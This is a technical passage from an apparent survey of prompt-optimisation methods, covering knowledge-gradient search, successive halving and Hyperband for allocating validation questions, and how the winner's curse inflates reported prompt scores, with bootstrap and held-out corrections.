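The method chooses the points to minimise the average squared distance between $T$ and the nearest point. Each point's weight is the probability that $T$ lies closer to it than to any other point. Han and colleagues published tables of suitable points. For 10 degrees of freedom and five points, the values are −2.10, −0.88, 0, 0.88 and 2.10, with weights of about 8%, 25%, 33%, 25% and 8%. No such points exist for one or two degrees of freedom, because the distribution then has no finite variance, so the starting value of $a$ must be above 1.

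In the three-prompt example, where the distribution is normal, the five-point approximation gives KG values of 0.150 for B and 0.049 for C, compared with exact values of 0.153 and 0.060. Each point is the average of the outcomes it represents, so the approximation can underestimate a KG value but never overestimate it. It is least accurate for prompts like C, which become the best choice only after an unusually good result. If that result would have to lie beyond the outermost point, the approximate value is exactly 0.

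The remaining task is to find the configuration with the highest approximate value. Wang and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem that selects several configurations together. It chooses the configuration $x$ to test and, for each possible outcome $t_j$, the configuration $y^j$ that would then be best:

$$\max \ \Big(\tau + \sum_j w_j\, p_{y^j}\Big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \tau \ \le\ \sum_j w_j\, q_{y^j}(x)\, t_j$$

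The sum in the objective is the average current prediction for the selected $y^j$, and $\tau$ is the average amount by which the test result raises their predictions. Each $q_{y^j}(x)$ contains a division by $\sqrt{a_n d(x)/b_n}$, so the method multiplies both sides of the constraint by that square root to remove it from the denominator. Because the configurations consist of zeros and ones and the square root is the length of a vector, the problem is a mixed-integer second-order cone program, which commercial and academic software can solve.

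The constraint needs further rewriting first, because it multiplies the variables in $x$ by the variables in $y^j$. For two zero-one variables $x_k$ and $y_l$, a new variable $u$ can replace the product, subject to three linear conditions: $u \le x_k$, $u \le y_l$ and $u \ge x_k + y_l - 1$. With 54 variables and five outcomes, there can be up to 14,580 such products. Moazeni and colleagues also developed a faster method that replaces the cone program with a sequence of integer linear programs.

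### When enumeration is enough

SOPL's experiments did not need this machinery. In their preprint, Wang and colleagues specify only one rule for the search space, that a configuration takes exactly one choice for each feature. Both $p_y$ and $q_y(x)$ add up contributions from the individual choices. For any value $t$, the best configuration therefore consists of the best choice for each feature:

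$$\max_{y \in \mathcal{X}} \left(p_y + q_y(x)\,t\right) = \sum_{\text{features } f}\ \max_{c \in f} \left(\theta_c + s_c(x)\,t\right)$$

where $\theta_c$ is the estimated effect of choice $c$ and $s_c(x)$ is how far that estimate moves for each unit of $T$. The program compares the four templates with each other, then the 20 sets of demonstrations, and so on. It looks at 54 numbers instead of 27,360 configurations.

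With five representative points, this means computing 270 numbers for each candidate test and about 7.4 million for all 27,360 candidates. An ordinary computer can do that in about a second, less time than it takes to score a single prompt. The program could even avoid the approximation, because the exact expectation also splits into one part per feature. Frazier and colleagues' method would then never have to sort more than 20 lines at a time. Han and colleagues proved a similar result for features that the user can switch on or off independently.

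Greedy choice and Thompson sampling become just as simple. Within each feature, greedy choice picks the option with the highest estimate, and Thompson sampling picks the option with the highest random draw.

The conic program is more useful when rules link the features. In Moazeni and colleagues' insurance example, a campaign has 38 zero-one variables, and several such rules limit the choice to 34,560 possible campaigns. For example, a campaign cannot emphasise telematics, which tracks how people drive, to customers earning more than $100,000, or online services to customers over 45. The best advertisement therefore depends on the customer group, so the program cannot choose each feature separately.

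The program is also worthwhile when the space is much larger. Ten features with 20 choices each produce about 10 trillion configurations. The split still makes it quick to calculate the KG value of any one configuration, but there are too many to calculate them all between evaluations. A simple alternative is to calculate KG for a large random sample of configurations and test the one with the highest value.

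### What the guarantees cover

In the supplement to *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs*, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik (2009) prove that KG is optimal when only one evaluation remains, because by definition it maximises the expected value of the beliefs after that evaluation. They also prove that the gap between KG and the best possible rule shrinks to zero as the number of evaluations grows without limit, so KG is certain to identify the best alternative eventually.

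Han and colleagues extended this property, called consistency, to regression with an unknown noise level. In outline, they argue that in an endless search over a finite set, KG must test some configurations infinitely often, and the KG values of those configurations fall to zero as the uncertainty about their scores disappears. If another configuration kept a positive KG value, it would eventually have the highest one and KG would test it. Every KG value therefore falls to zero, and they show that the uncertainty about every configuration's score must disappear as well.

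Greedy choice has no such guarantee. In the three-prompt example, if A keeps scoring around 62%, greedy choice will never test B, however good B is.

The proof assumes that the regression is correct. If a certain tone works well only with a certain role, an additive model will mispredict some combinations no matter how many evaluations are run. The guarantee is also about endless searches, so it is of little help with 30 evaluations and 50 unknown effects.

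Even the result for the last evaluation does not fully apply to SOPL. KG assumes that the search returns the configuration with the highest predicted score, which may be one it never tested, but SOPL returns the instruction with the highest validation score. In the last round, KG can therefore use the evaluation of one configuration to learn about another that remains untested, which SOPL cannot return. The mismatch matters less early in the search, when later rounds can still test any configuration that looks promising. A search could avoid it by restricting the final test to configurations with a good chance of beating the highest score so far.

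### Looking only one step ahead

KG calculates the value of each evaluation as if it were the last. A perfect rule would plan all 30 together, accounting for how each possible result would affect later choices, but there are too many possible sequences for this to be practical. KG's shortcut fails when one evaluation is too noisy to change the choice of prompt but several together would be informative.

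Prompt C shows how this can happen. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.4, so that each evaluation gives about as much information as a single question. The table shows how much repeated evaluations of C would raise the best predicted score, with A's prediction fixed at 0.5.

| Evaluations of C | Expected rise in the best predicted score | Average per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
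| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0042 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0189 | 0.0038 |
| 10 | 0.0365 | 0.0037 |
| 20 | 0.0547 | 0.0027 |

One evaluation of C has almost no value, because even a good result would rarely move C above A. A second evaluation adds six times as much value as the first. KG uses only the value in the first row, so it may neglect C even when the budget allows ten evaluations.

Frazier and Powell (2010) show in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* that information need not have diminishing returns, although people often expect each measurement to add less than the one before. As a result, when many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to divide the measurements equally among them all.

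Suppose, for example, that there are 30 prompts and a budget of 30 evaluations, and that the beliefs about the prompts are independent, with equal means and standard deviations of 0.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, testing every prompt once raises the expected best prediction by 0.35, while testing only ten prompts three times each raises it by 0.43. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, testing every prompt once is better, with a gain of 1.02 compared with 0.86 for testing ten prompts three times each.

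This weakness is therefore most serious for searches that score prompts on only a few questions at a time. SOPL normally uses 100 questions, so a single full evaluation is quite informative about the instruction it tests. It is less informative about the configuration, because the same configuration can produce a different instruction next time.

A variant called KG(*) looks further ahead by considering repeated evaluations of the same prompt. It calculates the average gain per evaluation for each number of repeats the remaining budget allows, and uses the highest average as the prompt's value. For C in the noisy example, this value is 0.0039, reached at six or seven repeats, compared with 0.0006 under ordinary KG. KG(*) does not plan combinations of different prompts that would be informative only together.

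## Spending fewer questions on weak prompts

SOPL runs every prompt it tests on the whole validation set, so much of the effort goes to prompts that have no chance of being the best. If one prompt has a true accuracy of 70% and another 30%, testing each on twenty questions will rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. Separating 70% from 68% with reasonable confidence takes over 4,000 questions per prompt. A search can therefore also decide sequentially how many questions to give each prompt.

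### Successive halving

The simplest rule tests all the prompts on a few questions, drops the worse half, gives the rest more questions, and repeats. Karnin, Koren and Somekh proposed it for bandit problems in 2013. Jamieson and Talwalkar applied it to tuning learning algorithms in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015). A search with 32 prompts and 100 validation questions could run as follows.

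| Round | Prompts left | Questions answered per prompt so far | New model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 6 | 192 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 96 |
| 3 | 8 | 25 | 104 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The search returns the better of the last two prompts. It uses 592 calls, while testing all 32 prompts in full would take 3,200. (The original rule divides a budget of $B$ calls equally among the rounds, so each of the $|S_k|$ prompts left in round $k$ gets about $B/(|S_k|\log_2 n)$ new questions, where $n$ is the starting number. The table spends more on the first round because it doubles the running total instead.)

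SOPL's budget of 3,000 calls would be enough for five such tournaments, which would test 160 prompts in total instead of 30. If scores are roughly normal, the best of 160 random prompts scores about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the best of 30. On a task where the standard deviation between prompts is 10 points, testing the extra prompts would gain about six points, provided the early rounds never drop the best prompt.

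The saving is largest when most prompts are clearly bad. The number of questions needed to separate two prompts grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. Suppose the runner-up is 2 points behind the best of 32 prompts and the other 30 are 20 points behind. If a 20-point gap takes one unit of questions to detect, a 2-point gap takes 100. An even split would need 100 units for each of the 32 prompts, or 3,200 in total. An ideal split would give 100 units to each of the top two and one to each of the others, for a total of 230. Successive halving doesn't require knowing the gaps in advance, and Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that it needs at most the ideal number of questions times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

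A search can also drop prompts more gradually. *GAAPO* (2025) describes a genetic algorithm that removes the worst 40% of the remaining prompts after every ten questions. With 50 prompts and 50 questions, this reduced the number of calls from 2,500 to about 1,200. A bandit rule used about 1,500 calls, and both methods still identified good prompts.

### Hyperband

Testing each prompt on only six questions can eliminate the best one. Suppose the best prompt has a true accuracy of 70%, while the others average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best prompt then has about a 17% chance of being eliminated in the first round. With 25 questions per prompt, the risk would fall to about 2%, but that round alone would take 800 calls. With a fixed number of calls, the user can score many prompts roughly or a few accurately. The right choice depends on how much the prompts differ, which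 nobody knows beforehand.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, avoid the choice by trying several compromises. Hyperband runs successive halving repeatedly, in what they call brackets. The first bracket starts with many candidates and very short tests, and each later one starts with fewer candidates and longer tests. The last bracket gives every candidate a full evaluation, so it is plain random search. Schneider and colleagues give an example for 80 validation questions, with at least 10 per prompt:

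| Bracket | Prompts and questions in each round | Calls if earlier answers are reused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 on 10, 4 on 20, 2 on 40, 1 on 80 | 200 |
| 2 | 6 on 20, 3 on 40, 1 on 80 | 220 |
| 3 | 4 on 40, 2 on 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 4 on 80 | 320 |

The whole schedule draws 22 prompts and uses 980 calls, about as many as 12 full evaluations. It tests eight of the prompts on all 80 questions.

This protection wastes some evaluations, because some brackets are always a poor fit for the task. When Li and colleagues tuned image classifiers, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. But on two of the three image sets, repeating the most aggressive bracket did much better than Hyperband. A user who already knows that bad candidates can be spotted early would do better to skip the cautious brackets.

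Prompts are in one way easier to judge from partial results than the classifiers. A half-trained classifier can score badly because it learns slowly, so its early score may be misleading even if it is measured precisely. A prompt's score on ten randomly chosen questions is noisy, but on average it equals the score on the full set.

### TRIPLE and the best arm of a bandit

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, brought successive halving to prompts. They treat each prompt as an arm of a bandit and each model call as a pull. Only the final choice counts, a problem that statisticians call fixed-budget best-arm identification. TRIPLE is a family of four methods for it:

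- TRIPLE-SH is successive halving.
- TRIPLE-CR can drop a prompt after any call, without waiting for the end of a round.
- TRIPLE-CLST groups prompts with similar embeddings, looks for the best group, and then searches inside it.
- TRIPLE-GSE works in rounds like TRIPLE-SH, but fits a model to the prompts' embeddings and drops those with the lowest predicted scores.

The main experiment had 30 candidate prompts and a budget of 150 calls, or five per prompt. On 12 tasks, TRIPLE-SH scored 15% higher than an even split of the calls with both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It beat UCB, a bandit rule that gives little-tested options a bonus, by 5% and 6% respectively. These are relative gains, so a 15% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to 57.5%. Shi and colleagues chose the 12 tasks from a set of 47, leaving out those on which all prompts did very well or very badly.

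They also used the methods for the selection step in APE. With GPT-3.5 and the same 150 calls, an even split averaged 0.59 over the 12 tasks, TRIPLE-CR 0.66, TRIPLE-CLST 0.71 and TRIPLE-GSE 0.72. On the task of naming the larger animal, TRIPLE-GSE raised the score from 0.56 to 0.84.

An even split over 30 generated prompts is close to a weak form of random search. Five questions per prompt give a standard error of about 22 points, so the choice is largely luck. None of the baselines tested a few random prompts on 30 questions each, which might have done better. The advantage over an even split also depends on the tight budget. TRIPLE-GSE still led by 17% at 10 calls per prompt and by about 8% at 20, but at 30 all the methods performed about equally well.

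With 150 prompts and 100 calls, a search cannot try every prompt, so only methods that generalise from one prompt to another can work. In this setting, TRIPLE-GSE beat a Gaussian process with expected improvement by 28% on GPT-3.5 and 42% on Llama 2.

### HbBoPs against random search

Schneider and colleagues made the most direct comparison between random search and sequential designs. Their method, HbBoPs, uses Hyperband to decide how many questions each prompt gets. Hyperband normally draws its prompts at random, but HbBoPs usually chooses them by expected improvement, using the deep-kernel Gaussian process described earlier. It still proposes one prompt in ten at random, in case the model is misleading.

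Each of the ten tasks had a pool of 250 prompts, made by combining five instructions with 50 lists of demonstrations. The lists came from 25 sets of five examples, each in two orders. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 100 instructions per task, and a clustering method picked five different ones. Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all in use in 2024, answered the questions. Each search had a budget of 25 full evaluations and was repeated 30 times for each of the 30 pairs of task and model.

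The table gives the test error of the chosen prompt on a scale where 0 is the best prompt in the pool and 1 is the worst. The figures for single models are averages of the published results for each task.

| Method | Questions per prompt | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | All | 0.149 | 0.231 | 0.262 | 0.214 |
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | All | 0.150 | 0.229 | 0.256 | 0.211 |
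| MIPROv2 | All | 0.132 | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.198 |
| EASE | All | 0.145 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.195 |
| BOPCA | All | 0.146 | 0.213 | 0.218 | 0.192 |
| HDBO | All | 0.137 | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.185 |
| TRIPLE-SH | Varies | 0.135 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| TRIPLE-GSE | Varies | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| HbBoPs | Varies | 0.130 | 0.157 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

Plain Bayesian optimisation fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the prompt's embedding. BOPCA first reduces the embedding to ten dimensions, and HDBO adjusts the prior for inputs with many dimensions.

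All the sequential designs beat random search on average, but those that test every prompt on the full set of questions did so by a small margin. The best of these, HDBO, reduced the error by 14%. HbBoPs and TRIPLE-SH test weak prompts on fewer questions. HbBoPs reduced the error by 30%, and TRIPLE-SH achieved 86% of that improvement without a belief model. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came from using fewer questions on weak prompts.

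The differences in accuracy are modest. On a task where prompts in the pool range from 50% to 80% accuracy, the gap between random search and HbBoPs is about two percentage points. The reduction in error also varied by model. It was 37% for Mistral 7B and 32% for Llama 3 8B, but only 13% for Claude 3 Haiku, for which TRIPLE-GSE did worse than random search. HbBoPs had a lower average error than random search in 26 of the 30 task-model pairs.

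Two features of the set-up favoured random search. The pool held only 250 prompts, so 25 random draws covered a tenth of it, and the best of those 25 would rank about tenth in the pool on average. The methods that use full evaluations also began with ten random prompts, so they used their models to choose only the other 15. A larger pool or a longer search might have widened the gap between these methods and random search.

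HbBoPs's lead over TRIPLE-SH depends on when the search stops. The table shows the median reduction in test error over the ten tasks.

| Model | A quarter of the budget | Half | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.6% | 2.7% | −0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.9% | 1.6% | −0.1% |

At the full budget, TRIPLE-SH had the lower test error in 16 of the 30 pairs and HbBoPs in 13, with one tie. Schneider and colleagues suggest that both methods often find the best prompt in the pool at that budget. They report that HbBoPs led HDBO by about 35% at a quarter of the budget. HDBO had completed only about six evaluations by then, all of them random starts, so this was a lead over random search.

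Hyperband's hedge was also incomplete on the larger tasks. With the maths task's 1,319 validation questions, the schedule has eight brackets, which together need over 40 full evaluations even when earlier answers are reused. A budget of 25 full evaluations runs out in the sixth bracket, before reaching the bracket that works like random search. On that task, Hyperband was close to repeated successive halving with different starting sizes.

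### Predicting scores or stopping early

Schneider and colleagues also tested the two ideas in HbBoPs separately, running Hyperband with random proposals and their Gaussian process with full evaluations only. They plot the results and report the percentage differences between variants, and the validation errors below are derived from those differences. The errors are again scaled so that the best prompt in the pool scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

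| Variant | Half the budget | Full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | 0.142 | 0.088 |
| Deep-kernel predictions, full evaluations | 0.115 | 0.047 |
| Random proposals, Hyperband | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Deep-kernel predictions and Hyperband (HbBoPs) | 0.048 | 0.029 |

Random search had a validation error of about 0.099 at the full budget. Good predictions alone reduced it to 0.047, and stopping early alone reduced it to 0.042. Using both reduced it to 0.029, so combining them helped, but much of their benefit overlapped. At half the budget, stopping early helped far more than good predictions, because the variant that used predictions with full evaluations had tested only 12 prompts, ten of them chosen at random, and its predictions had hardly affected the search.

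Plain Bayesian optimisation was only slightly better than random search, even on validation questions. A user without a good model for the prompts would gain more from Hyperband with random proposals, which needs no embeddings or training.

These are validation errors, and the gains were smaller on new questions. HbBoPs's error was about 71% lower than random search's on the validation set but 30% lower on the test set. The test set had only 100 questions for eight of the ten tasks, so the prompt that defines an error of 0 owed its score partly to luck, and no search could reliably have found it. The variants ranked in the same order on the test set, and Schneider and colleagues found the difference between each variant and the next statistically significant. However, their analysis compares scores from many points along the same searches, which makes the evidence look stronger than 30 repetitions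 can justify.

### Which questions to ask

A fair comparison tests competing prompts on the same questions. If two prompts each have 60% accuracy and answer 50 different questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 9.8 points. If they answer the same 50 and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 6.9 points, the same reduction as doubling the number of questions. Schneider and colleagues tested the use of shared questions in Hyperband and found a small benefit that was not statistically significant.

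Reusing answers made a much larger difference. When a prompt advances to the next round, the program keeps the answers already collected for it and asks only the additional questions. Variants that drew a new set of questions each time ended with clearly worse prompts for the same number of calls. Reuse relies on the model giving much the same answer if asked again, which is less certain when its output is partly random.

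The original Hyperband returns the candidate with the lowest error seen so far, but a prompt can answer ten out of ten questions correctly by luck. If 128 prompts all had a true accuracy of 60% and their results were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one got all ten right. When Schneider and colleagues let such scores count, the search soon stopped improving because scores from longer tests could not beat them. HbBoPs therefore returns the best of the prompts that have been tested on every validation question.

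### Newer ways to share out the questions

Recent methods apply the same ideas within a search that also writes new prompts. *HERO* (2026) compares four new prompts with the current one on the same 50 questions, then assigns two more batches of 50 to the comparisons that need them. It replaces the current prompt only if the estimated improvement is more than one percentage point. After five rounds, the accepted prompts and other promising ones compete in a final race, which uses at most 75% of the evaluations needed to test them all in full.

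*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) chooses how many answers to generate per question along with the prompt, which multiplies the options to compare. It first uses part of the budget to test the prompts briefly and equally, and removes the clearly weak ones before the main elimination starts. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) extends elimination to cases where prompts must meet a minimum on a second measure, so a prompt can be eliminated for missing that minimum even if it scores highest on the first measure.

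The knowledge gradient can also allocate questions among prompts. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) uses it as one of several rules for choosing which of six system prompts to test on the next multiple-choice question. The rule divides the expected gain by the prompt's typical response length, since a prompt that asks for reasoning uses more tokens than one that asks for a letter. Looking only one step ahead can be a weakness here, because each evaluation is a single answer.

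Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, separate quick screening from full evaluation. Their program shows a model some of the errors a prompt produced on a few questions and asks for a revision. It tests the revision on the same questions and keeps it if it scores higher than the original. This is a lenient test, since the model wrote the revision to fix errors on those questions. Once the pool holds 100 prompts, the program gives 20 of them a full evaluation and returns the best.

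The study compared two methods of choosing which 20 of the 100 prompts to test. One took the starting prompt and 19 others at random. The other trained a small neural network on the scores so far and favoured prompts that had high predicted scores and differed from those already tested. On five benchmarks with Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the best result was 11.2 points above the starting prompt, but neither method was consistently better. Predictions can add little with a pool of this size, because the best of 20 prompts chosen at random from 100 already ranks about fifth on average.

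## Why the winning score overstates the gain

Most prompt searches end by picking the prompt with the highest validation score. That score is usually higher than the prompt would get on new questions, because most winning prompts are partly good and partly lucky with the validation questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It can happen even if the model has never seen the questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that researchers keep separate evaluation data for prompts because of this selection, rather than to stop the model from learning the answers.

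Suppose 30 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the search scores each one on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 70%. The user would record a gain of ten points, but all of it would be selection bias, because the other 29 prompts are just as accurate.

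### Shared questions and real differences

The bias is smaller when every prompt answers the same questions. If the validation set happens to contain many hard questions, all the scores fall together and the ranking stays the same. A prompt can win by luck only because of error it does not share with the others. If any two prompts' errors have correlation $r$, the expected bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With a correlation of 0.5, a ten-point bias falls to about seven points.

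Real differences between the prompts also reduce it, since a clearly better prompt does not need luck to win. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula for this. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, $e$ the standard deviation of the unshared errors, and $\kappa_K$ the expected highest value among $K$ standard normal draws. On average, the winner's true lead over the average prompt and the overstatement of its score are

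$$\text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

The table applies the formula to 30 prompts with accuracies around 60% and 100 validation questions. All figures are in percentage points.

| Standard deviation between prompts | True lead, independent errors | Overstatement, independent errors | True lead, correlation 0.5 | Overstatement, correlation 0.5 |
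|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 2.3 |

The winning score overstates the gain most when the prompts hardly differ, which is also when a search has least to gain. A winning validation score of 70% could therefore come from a good prompt on a task where wording matters, or from an ordinary prompt on a task where it does not.

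Hu and Tang checked the formula on rewritten instructions for Qwen models, scoring each instruction on several hundred extra questions. With 16 validation questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over its rivals was real, depending on the model and task. The formula's prediction of this share was off by an average of about six percentage points across nine model-task combinations and a range of validation set sizes. It tended to overestimate the share when a few rewrites had very low accuracy, because the true accuracies were then far from normally distributed.

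### Measuring the chance baseline

Nobody knows the correlation between the errors in advance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) estimates the effect of chance directly from the answers the prompts have already produced, using a paired bootstrap that compares each prompt with the starting prompt.

1. Draw a new set of test questions from the original set, with replacement, so that some questions appear more than once and others not at all.
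2. Use the stored answers to recalculate every prompt's gain over the starting prompt on the new set.
3. From each gain, subtract the gain that the same prompt had on the original set. What remains varies around zero, as the gains would if no prompt were better than the starting one.
4. Record the largest remainder.

The program repeats this 4,000 times. The average of the recorded values is the chance baseline, which is the gain expected from the best prompt if no prompt were truly better. The share of repetitions in which the largest remainder is at least as big as the actual best gain serves as a p-value. The method needs no further model calls, and it preserves the correlation between the prompts' errors because all the prompts share each new set of questions.

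Marchenko and Somov applied the test to prompts from optimisers such as APE and EvoPrompt, and to eleven small edits of the starting prompt. They ran the prompts on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is a prompt's lowest accuracy on any group of questions. In CivilComments, where the model must recognise toxic comments, the groups are eight identities a comment may mention. In MultiNLI, where it must recognise contradictions, the groups are ten genres of text. A third benchmark covers toxic comments in six languages.

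| Benchmark | Prompts compared | Best gain (points) | Chance baseline (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than chance alone would give on average. Of the 36, 31 significantly changed the model's accuracy on whichever class it handled worse, toxic or harmless comments, but they mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The gain on MultiNLI was well above its chance baseline and is probably real.

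Worst-group accuracy is especially sensitive to chance, because each group contains only part of the test and the worst group can change from one sample to the next. For accuracy over the whole test, the chance baselines were only 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 points, but those tests had between 2,900 and 5,000 questions. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so the 0.8 points on CivilComments would become about five points on a set of 100.

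Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain. In the multilingual benchmark, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the language with the lowest accuracy, by a significant 6.1 points. German then had the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points.

Selection can also make a search look worse than it was. For 12 searches on the multilingual benchmark, Marchenko and Somov checked whether the optimiser had rejected a better prompt than the one it returned. The candidate that scored highest on the test questions appeared to be 2.1 points better than the returned prompt. When they instead picked the best candidate on half of the questions and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, it was 0.1 points worse.

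### Validation sets of 16 and 256 questions

A noisy validation set inflates the reported score and can also make the search return a worse prompt. Hu and Tang ran MIPROv2 with 16 proposed instructions and 24 trials, using either 16 or 256 validation questions, and measured the gain on 600 held-out questions. Qwen3.5 4B answered the questions and Qwen3.8 27B wrote the instructions. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into 50 types, the held-out gain was 5.8 points with the small validation set and 11.4 with the large one. The large set did better in all five repetitions. On the validation questions, the gains were almost equal, at 11.2 points with the small set and 12.1 with the large one, so a user who saw only the validation scores would have missed the difference.

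On Banking77, which sorts customer messages into 77 categories, MIPROv2 with the small set returned prompts that were on average 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, although they were five points better judging by their validation scores. With the large set, there was practically no change. Because the small set has 16 questions, scores move in steps of more than six points and ties are common. In three of the ten searches with the small set, between six and nine candidates tied for first place, and MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt.

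The overstatement can grow when a search keeps scoring prompts on the same questions. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, and each round they kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current version. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 validation questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not solve the problem. Requiring a statistically significant improvement on the 16 questions reduced the final gain on TREC by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another, because the rule also rejected most of the useful rewrites.

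Small validation sets are hard to avoid when scoring is expensive. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that picks the winning prompt by its score on 24 tasks, graded by a model whose grades vary between runs. The paper acknowledges that the winning score is inflated and suggests using more validation tasks or repeating the grading.

### More prompts or more questions

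The larger validation set in the MIPROv2 experiment required 16 times as many model calls. With a fixed budget of calls, testing each prompt on more questions means testing fewer prompts. The formula above gives the expected results for 3,000 calls if the prompts' accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of five points and the errors are independent.

| Prompts | Questions per prompt | True lead of the winner | Overstatement | Apparent lead |
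|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 100 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| 60 | 50 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 25.7 |

The true lead hardly changes, because less reliable selection roughly cancels the benefit of testing more prompts. The apparent lead, however, almost triples. Anyone comparing these searches by their validation scores would prefer the one with 100 prompts, even though it is the worst of the four. If the prompts differed more, with a standard deviation of ten points, the search with 60 prompts would do best, though only slightly better than those with 30 and 100.

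Hu and Tang found the same pattern with GEPA, a search method in which a model reads a prompt's failures and writes a revision. They compared searches at 2,250 calls each.

| Task | Validation questions | Prompts in the pool | Gain on validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| TREC | 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| TREC | 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
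| Banking77 | 16 | 91 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 32 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

On each task, the held-out gains did not differ significantly between the largest and smallest validation sets, although the apparent gains differed by a factor of about three on TREC and five on Banking77. The comparison somewhat favoured the small sets, because the searches with 16 questions made about ten times as many revision requests to the larger model, and these did not count towards the limit of 2,250 calls.

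Successive halving reduces the trade-off by testing only the finalists on the full set of questions. Some bias remains if the program reuses earlier answers, because a prompt's final score then includes the lucky answers that helped it survive the early rounds.

### Correcting the reported score

The simplest correction is to score the starting prompt and the winner on questions the search never used. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 of their rewriting runs with 16 validation questions. The runs' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. An audit with 64 new questions took 128 model calls and removed the average bias. The typical error was still 5.7 points, almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2, so a small audit can correct the average bias but can't measure the gain from any one search precisely.

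*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate procedure called SIREN. SIREN starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of new questions.

1. Split the pool randomly into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on one half and convert the scores into weights, with larger weights for better prompts.
3. Take the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half.
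4. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.

Within each split, one set of questions determines the prompt weights and a separate set is used to measure performance. A bootstrap that randomly reweights the questions then gives a confidence interval. The interval accounts for uncertainty in both the prompt weights and the scores, and it can be calculated without rerunning the search. Gradual weights make these intervals more reliable than always choosing the top prompt does. In a simulation with two nearly equal prompts, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in as few as 89.8% of trials when the top prompt was always chosen, and in at least 93.7% with gradual weights.

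However, the weights in the main experiments varied little with score. Each prompt's weight was proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 70% accuracy received only 1.1 times the weight of one with 60%. SIREN's result was therefore close to the shortlist's plain average accuracy and did not estimate the accuracy of the best prompt.

Xu and colleagues tested eleven open models on maths and law questions, using random search and DSPy, a toolkit that includes MIPROv2. The winning prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value for SIREN's weighted choice, with larger gaps for random search than for DSPy. These gaps are hard to interpret because much of the difference may be a real one between the best prompt and the average one. When the researchers compared each method with its own target on new data, the errors were almost identical, at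 0.22 points for the winning prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

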